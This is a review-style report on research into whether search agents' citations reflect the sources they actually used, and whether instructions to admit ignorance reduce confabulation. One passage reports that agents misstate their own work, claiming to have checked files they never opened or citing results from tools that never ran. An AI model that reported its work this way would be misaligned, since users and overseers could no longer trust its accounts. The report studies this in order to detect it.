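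The citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims (about 13%) on the three question sets based on Wikipedia, but for only 25 of 864 (2.9%) on a fourth set based on ordinary web pages.

Without the controls, the raw numbers can be badly misleading. In one version of the test, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 79 to 90% of reruns, but it cited it every time without the added words, so the high rate isn't evidence of unfaithful citation. The original study had no such control and counted only reruns in which the copied words reappeared, so its 57% isn't comparable with these rates.

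This test shows that a superficial match can be enough for the model to cite a passage. The model may well have learned about Ledger from the article before citing the cartoon, so the test doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The cartoon passage already mentioned Batman and the Joker, so the added words also make it look a little like real evidence.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. Two scored about the same and the third slightly worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one. All the models received the same fixed passages, so agents that do their own searching might behave differently.

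#### Changing the fact on the page

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) directly tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages. They took questions whose answers included a number, usually a date, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the questions again. A model that gave the false number must have used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory.

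The tests covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The share of answers that came from memory instead of the page was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A larger model has memorized more, so it has more chances to answer that way. Size isn't the only factor, though, because Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%.

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters included a citation in 89 to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as in their answers from the passages. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the presence of a citation whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. The citations on answers from memory were also wrong, because the researchers had removed the remembered date from every passage.

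The share of answers from memory depends on how far the new date is from the true one. In the main test, the gap was 18 to 40 years. When it was two to five years, the share fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the larger one. When it was more than a century, the shares rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Some models may therefore have read the page and rejected an implausible date, rather than never using the page.

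In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the date on the page, stated the date it remembered and said the source looked wrong, which is what a reader would want. The other models almost never did this. The researchers counted answers like this as coming from the page.

A model was more likely to ignore the passages when it could answer the question without them, but it still usually followed them. The 7-billion-parameter model could answer 220 of the questions without passages. It answered from memory on 13.2% of these, compared with 2.9% of the questions it couldn't answer alone.

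These are all small open models, far weaker than those in current search products, and the test covers only claims that contain a number. Such measurements can also easily go wrong. An earlier version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true date in a title and appear to be using its memory. Fixing this roughly halved the rates.

A developer could run the same substitution on a commercial model by supplying edited search results and comparing the answers. For example, if an agent is supposed to answer from company manuals, changing one price in a manual would show whether the agent reads it.

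### Links, tags and later checks

Different ways of getting citations from an agent prevent different failures. The simplest is to ask for links in the prompt. The model then writes each address as ordinary text, and may copy it from a search result or produce it from memory.

A harness can instead have the model mark claims with tags that point only to retrieved passages, as in Claude's November 2025 prompt, and the software then adds the pages' addresses. In the controlled runs by Amani and colleagues, all 6,790 pages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited were in its search results. DeepSeek's app also ties every citation to a search result. GPT-5.3-chat's citations are tied to results less strictly, but 526 of its 534 citations still came from them. Most models cite what they found when search works, so tags probably matter more when a search fails or returns nothing useful.

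A developer can also add a step after the model has written its answer. One such step searches for pages that support the finished answer and attaches them as citations. Wallat and colleagues describe these citations as unfaithful by design, since the pages can't have influenced an answer that already existed. Another step compares each claim with the page it cites and flags or removes the claims that don't match. The last column of the table refers to this comparison.

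| Failure | Prompt asking for links | Tags limited to search results | Check of each claim against its page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents an address | Can happen | Prevented | Caught if the check tries to open the page |
| The link is dead | Can happen | Can happen | Caught if the check tries to open the page |
| The page doesn't support the claim | Can happen | Can happen | Often caught |
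| The claim has no citation | Can happen | Can happen | Caught only if the check covers uncited claims |
| The page supports the claim, but the answer came from memory | Can happen | Can happen | Not caught |
| The source is unsuitable | Can happen | Can happen | Caught only if the check also judges sources |

How well a check works depends on the model used. Abbas and colleagues tested small models that classify whether one text implies another, a common way to check citations automatically. These models did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on memory.

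The small checkers apparently failed to notice a changed date. The researchers instead say that a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with it, so the check has nothing to find. That is true of ordinary answers, but it can't explain this result, because the cited page in the test never contained the remembered date and a careful reader would have seen the mismatch at once. A stronger checker should be better at noticing changed dates. But when the page and the model's memory agree, checking whether the page supports the answer can't show which one the answer came from.

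Abbas and colleagues found a signal that works somewhat better. They compared the probability the model assigned to a date with and without the passages. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, this comparison identified which was which about 79% of the time. But answers from memory were rare, and even at the method's best, fewer than half of the answers it flagged came from memory. It also mostly detected whether the model could have answered from memory, rather than whether it did. Companies generally don't give outsiders the probabilities this method needs for their strongest models.

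#### What the citation instruction changes

Most of these studies can't show whether a better citation instruction would help, because Seo and colleagues and Khan and Bhuyan each used one fixed prompt. Abbas and colleagues varied one part of theirs, the number of worked examples showing the model how to answer with citations. With four examples instead of none, the models answered from memory more often (12.6% of answers, up from 5.4%). The reason is unclear and the models were small, but the result suggests that examples meant to improve citation format may not make a model rely more on its sources.

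The wording of the request may matter more. In the tests by Walters and colleagues described earlier, models backed fewer false claims when the prompt let them reply "NOT SUPPORTED" than when it told them to add a citation, though the tasks also differed in other ways. A developer who writes "cite the sentence that supports each claim, and remove the claim if you can't find one" lets the model comply without citing a sentence that doesn't fit. A program can also check whether an exact quotation appears on the page, which is easier than judging whether a paraphrase is fair.

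### The agent's account of its own work

Agents often cite a page after reading only a short extract, although a citation suggests to most readers that the agent has read the whole page. GPT-5.6 Luna had read only an extract when it got PayPal's chief executive wrong.

Agents also make false statements about their work. In earlier examples, one agent claimed to have followed a procedure without opening the file it was supposed to check, and others reported results from tools that never ran.

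Such a statement is part of the answer, and the model generates it in the same way as everything else. Nothing forces the sentence "I checked the bank's website" to match what happened. The harness, in contrast, makes a log entry when it runs a tool, so a model can't create an entry just by claiming to have searched. That is why a log is better evidence than the agent's word. Different statements need different entries to confirm them:

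- **"I searched for this."** The log should contain a query on the subject.
- **"I read the page."** The log should show that the agent opened it. If it shows only a search, the agent saw no more than the search tool returned.
- **"I found nothing."** The log should contain the results, and someone has to read them to see whether the answer was there.

A log can also be wrong, as Pathirage and Srijomkwan's was for Gemini. Even a correct log shows only that a page reached the model, not that the answer depended on it. Testing that requires changing the page and asking again, as Abbas and colleagues did.

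Ordinary users may not see the whole log. In the exported chats that Amani and colleagues collected, the amount of detail varied by company. DeepSeek's exports left out the search queries, so a user could check which pages the agent cited but not what it had searched for.

Telling an agent to be honest about its tools may not be enough. Sethi and colleagues found no sign that telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the returned value made it more honest about broken tool results. However, that instruction didn't ask the model to report that a tool had failed. A better test would add a line such as "list the pages you opened, and say if a search failed", run the same questions with and without it, and compare each answer with the log.

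Without waiting for that result, a developer can have the harness list the searches it ran and the pages it fetched below the answer. The harness already has this information, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

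## Do instructions to admit ignorance reduce confabulation?

Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" usually reduces false answers, but it also makes the model withhold answers that would have been right. In a 2026 test on little-known facts, the instruction cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers from about 517 per 1,000 questions to 64, and its right answers from about 453 to 226. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

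### The usual advice

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page for developers, recommends three basic instructions. The first gives Claude explicit permission to admit uncertainty. The example prompt has Claude advise on a company takeover and say "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" if it is unsure or if the report it received leaves something out.

The second, for documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, is to have Claude copy the relevant passages word for word before its analysis and then work only from those. If it finds none, it should write "No relevant quotes found." The third is to have Claude check its draft by looking for a quotation to support each claim. It deletes any claim without one and leaves empty square brackets in its place.

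All three give the model something acceptable to write when it lacks evidence, as Paper Pilot's gap markers did. An older Anthropic page, *Minimizing hallucinations*, calls this a "way out". Its sample system prompt permits "I don't know", but the sample question is about the capital of Burkina Faso, which most models can probably name, so the example shows the wording but not the benefit. Anthropic now claims that permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no measurements.

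### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers optimise them for tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. If a model has a one in five chance of being right on a one-point question, a guess scores 0.2 points on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model optimised only for its score should never abstain.

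Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. On most leaderboards, then, a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The researchers doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests can offset this incentive to guess, and want the main tests to change their scoring.

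Search doesn't remove the incentive. If a search turns up no clear answer, guessing still scores better than reporting that.

The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from it. It also suggests why a mild instruction might fail. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The prompt didn't include a response to use if the model didn't know.

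### How sure is sure enough?

The instruction "Say so if you're unsure" doesn't specify how unsure the model has to be. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold, t, in a test's prompt or system message. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty makes the threshold the best policy. If q is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

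q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, this is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. When q is less than t, the model does better by abstaining.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since that would put the break-even point at two-thirds. Setting t to 0 restores ordinary scoring, and setting it to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

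All this assumes that the model can estimate q. Suppose a model is 90% confident about a group of questions but gets only half of them right. If the prompt tells it to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, it will answer all of them and lose an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 point per question. It would have scored higher by not answering, even though it followed the instruction as well as it could. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to meet whatever threshold the prompt sets behavioural calibration, and they leave open whether existing models have it.

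Another difficulty with copying the rule into a system prompt is that nobody deducts points from a deployed model. The sentence about penalties can change the answer only if training has taught the model to respond to such sentences.

### Errors avoided and right answers lost

A model can reach zero errors by refusing every question, so a falling error rate can't show whether an instruction works. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting the model answer or abstain, then making it give its best guess whenever it abstained. The guess shows whether abstaining avoided an error or withheld a right answer.

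They used PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises little-known facts. The table gives results per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Instruction | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Held back, would have been right | Held back, would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None | 453 | 517 | 3 | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 226 | 64 | 257 | 453 |
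| GPT-5 mini | Stated payoffs, confidence and principles | 364 | 200 | 86 | 350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 555 | 444 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 475 | 229 | 93 | 203 |

With the simple instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong and 53% of those that would have been right. It had some ability to identify its errors, but the instruction made it far too cautious. Gemini reacted more mildly. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answered only 2 questions in 1,000, so developers can't expect the same instruction to have the same effect on different models.

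Kalai and colleagues' scoring can be used to weigh the errors the instruction prevents against the right answers it loses. With no penalty for errors, the instruction halves GPT-5 mini's score, from 453 to 226. With a 1-point penalty, it raises the score from −64 to 162. The break-even penalty is about half a point, so the instruction helps GPT-5 mini whenever an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a 3-point penalty, GPT-5 mini scores 34 with the instruction, while Gemini scores −212 even with it, which is worse than answering nothing.

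Abstaining looks good on PopQA because its questions are hard for these models. Models make fewer errors on easier questions, so the same degree of caution would lose more right answers for each error it prevented.

#### Stating the payoffs

The researchers wrote the third instruction in the table themselves. It contains a request that the model state its confidence, five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under those payoffs, a model should answer only when q − (1 − q) is greater than 0.4, where q is its probability of being right, so q must be above 70%.

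GPT-5 mini got 64.5% of its answers right. If it had followed the payoffs and judged its own accuracy well, the figure would have been above 70%. It evidently became more careful but didn't meet the standard the prompt implied. Still, it answered almost twice as many questions as with the simple instruction and scored about the same with a 1-point penalty (164 against 162).

Zong and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. The payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect, while asking for a confidence level kept models from abstaining indiscriminately. But on GPT-5 mini, the prompt did slightly worse than a simpler method in which software ranked answers by the confidence the model stated and showed only the top ones. When both methods answered the same number of questions, the error rate was 35.5% with the prompt and 32.3% with the software.

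### Smaller tests of the instruction

Other tests found the same trade-off, mostly on weaker models. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain was enough on its own to reduce hallucination to 0% in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo still hallucinated in 6% of cases with the instruction, and in 4% when a software check was added.

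Worked examples can have a similar effect to instructions. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) compared four prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, using questions about dates and periods. The prompt with negative examples made the model abstain more often, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. Even the prompt with positive examples could push it towards "No Answer".

How often a model abstains also depends on the model and the questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models that each gave a sound description of 38.8% of the subjects they were asked about. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 30.0% of the subjects and Gemma 2 9B on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the time and Gemma hardly ever did. GPT-5 mini declined about half of the benchmark's questions, but only 3% of those in the test by Zong and colleagues when it had no special instruction. The questions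 and prompts differed, so the gap has several possible causes, but developers shouldn't assume that an abstention rate measured on one kind of question applies to another.

An agent that declines half of what users ask isn't much use. *KGHaluBench* recommends that when a model declines to answer, it also tell users where to find reliable information. An agent with a search tool should look there itself.

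*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on four kinds of failure: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. It found that remedies often reduced some of these failures but made others worse.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Unlike the questions discussed so far, some have no answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out something essential or ask about something nobody knows. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that include all three kinds. They found that a carefully written system prompt could increase abstention in practice, but they concluded that it did not fix the underlying problem that models can't reason well about uncertainty.

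Making models larger hardly helped either. Training them to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning most. This matters for search agents because many of them use reasoning models.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to say when it can't. This fits the earlier findings that models can partly recognise unsolvable problems. It is also a more hopeful account of the same weakness, because an instruction to admit ignorance could get models to report what they already register.

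Prompting a model to reason may also affect it differently than training it to reason. *CLEAR* (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions in which "None of the above" replaced the right answer. Prompting the models to reason step by step made most of them better at choosing that option, and this improvement was larger than the one in ordinary accuracy. But "None of the above" was the correct answer, and a model can reach it by ruling out the other options. Admitting ignorance about an open-ended question is harder because it gives no options to rule out.

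### Training a model to respect the threshold

Prompts can state a confidence threshold, but early attempts to train a model to follow one failed. Researchers put a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty. The trained model hallucinated about equally often whatever threshold it was given. He, He and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

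He and colleagues trace this to a routine step in the training method. The model answers each question several times, and the software scores the attempts, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread of the scores. If half the attempts are right and half wrong, the scores are 1 and −1 with t = 0.5, and 1 and −9 with t = 0.9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the model gets the same correction whether an error loses 1 point or 9. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

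The researchers removed the division. Large penalties could then have dominated training, so they also scaled down all the scores at high thresholds, which keeps the break-even point at t. With this method, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions when told to answer only if 10% sure, and 49% when told to answer only if 90% sure. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Versions trained with the older methods hardly changed.

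The model did respond to the number in the prompt, although 81% is still short of the 90% requested. The shortfall varied with the kind of question. The next table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between requested and achieved accuracy, counting the gap as zero when the model met the target.

| Questions | Model | Ordinary training | Threshold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-4B | 26 | 9 |
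| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-30B | 22 | 0 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | Qwen3-4B | 39 | 38 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | Qwen3-30B | 37 | 37 |

The average target was 45%, so a gap of 37 or 38 points means very few of the answers about obscure facts were right. Training reduced the total penalty for errors on those questions, apparently by making the models answer fewer of them, but the answers they still gave were about as unreliable as before. A model can detect a mistake in a calculation while working through it, but a false date or name may come with no such sign. These are the errors a search agent's users are most likely to meet when it answers from memory.

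These are small open models. The results don't show how well a current commercial model would follow a stated threshold without special training.

### Instructions to be brief

An instruction that doesn't mention uncertainty can also affect confabulation. In 2025 the company Giskard reported that telling models to be brief made them confabulate more on its Phare benchmark. Giskard sells testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models fail. The models it tested are also now old, and the finding needs independent replication on 2026 models before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

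A tight length limit plausibly favours false answers, because accepting a false premise takes one word while explaining what is wrong with it takes a sentence or two. The birthday prompt that Kalai and colleagues gave to DeepSeek-V3 had this problem, since its format left room only for a date. They didn't try the question without the format, so the format may have had nothing to do with the wrong dates.

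Longer answers aren't safer in general. In Naboulsi's study of citations, described earlier, asking for at least three paragraphs slightly increased the share of answers with an invented reference. A developer who needs short answers could instead keep admissions of ignorance just as short, for example by telling the agent to reply with one line or the words "not found".

### One hundred papers that don't exist

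In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested a whole system instead of a single instruction. They used three open models to run Munin, a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers. Munin searches a library of about 68,500 papers, reads them in full and answers questions about them.

In one test, researchers asked an agent about 100 papers that don't exist. They identified 80 by DOI, the permanent code for a published paper, and the other 20 by title and claim. The agent could search the web as well as the library.

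| Model | Declined | Possible confabulation | Unclear | Invented local citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72 | 4 | 24 | 0 |

In 20 of the 24 unclear cases, gpt-oss-20b made about ten tool calls and then returned a blank reply. It did not invent a paper, but the user could not tell whether the paper was missing or the software had crashed.

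The researchers counted an invented local citation only when the model cited a real paper from the library in response to a question about a nonexistent one. The zeros in the last column therefore don't rule out made-up DOIs that matched nothing in the library. The researchers scored any reply containing the standard refusal as correct, including 13 of Qwen3.8's 100 refusals that also cited a real paper. They read only four of those 13 to see whether the model had offered the paper as related reading or as the answer.

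#### When the source goes missing

A second test used 50 real questions, each dependent on one paper. The agent answered them once with the full library and once after the researchers had removed those papers. The researchers switched off web access so the agent couldn't find the papers elsewhere.

| Model | Declined with the paper present | Declined with the paper removed | Right at first, then declined | Right at first, then wrong |
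|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30% | 86% | 28 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 92% | 24 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 80% | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last two columns cover only the questions that a model got right when it had the paper. Most of those answers turned into refusals once the paper was removed, as a user would want. But the models also declined 30 to 42% of the questions when the paper was in the library. With web access, on a larger set of 199 questions, the two Qwen models declined only about 7%, so many of the false abstentions came from the agent's limited access to sources, not from a fixed level of caution.

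#### What the software did

Munin's reading tool must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none, much as Anthropic advises. If the tool read a paper but didn't find the answer, the software labels the result differently than if the tool couldn't open the paper or the paper isn't in the library. After a "not found" result, the model can still answer or decline.

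Fischer and colleagues never tested the instruction alone, so its contribution to the result is unknown. Their development records suggest that the software contributed a lot. On questions whose source was missing, correct abstention rose from 20.0% to 66.7% after an upgrade that added explicit detection of missing papers.

The material the software gives the model matters too. With no papers, Qwen3.8 declined 4.0% of the 199 questions and got 38.7% right. With the top five search results pasted into the prompt, it declined 49.8% and got 21.1% right. With the full system, it declined 7.5% and got 87.4% right. The prompts differed between these set-ups, but the pattern suggests that a few irrelevant papers can make a model decline questions it could have answered from memory.

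The researchers concluded that limits on an agent's behaviour belong in code. They had tried two prompt changes to control how often the agent used tools. One encouraged more thorough research and doubled the median number of tool calls from 10.5 to 20.5 without improving accuracy, and the effect of the other reversed within two runs. A hard limit of 30 calls worked. Their conclusion is reasonable for tool use, but we can learn little from it about instructions to admit ignorance, which had large effects on GPT-5 mini and Gemini with no extra software.

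Requiring a quotation doesn't rule out misreading. In about 9% of its answers, Munin's reading tool quoted a real sentence but misread it. A rule that removes unsupported claims would miss these errors, because each one comes with a genuine quotation.
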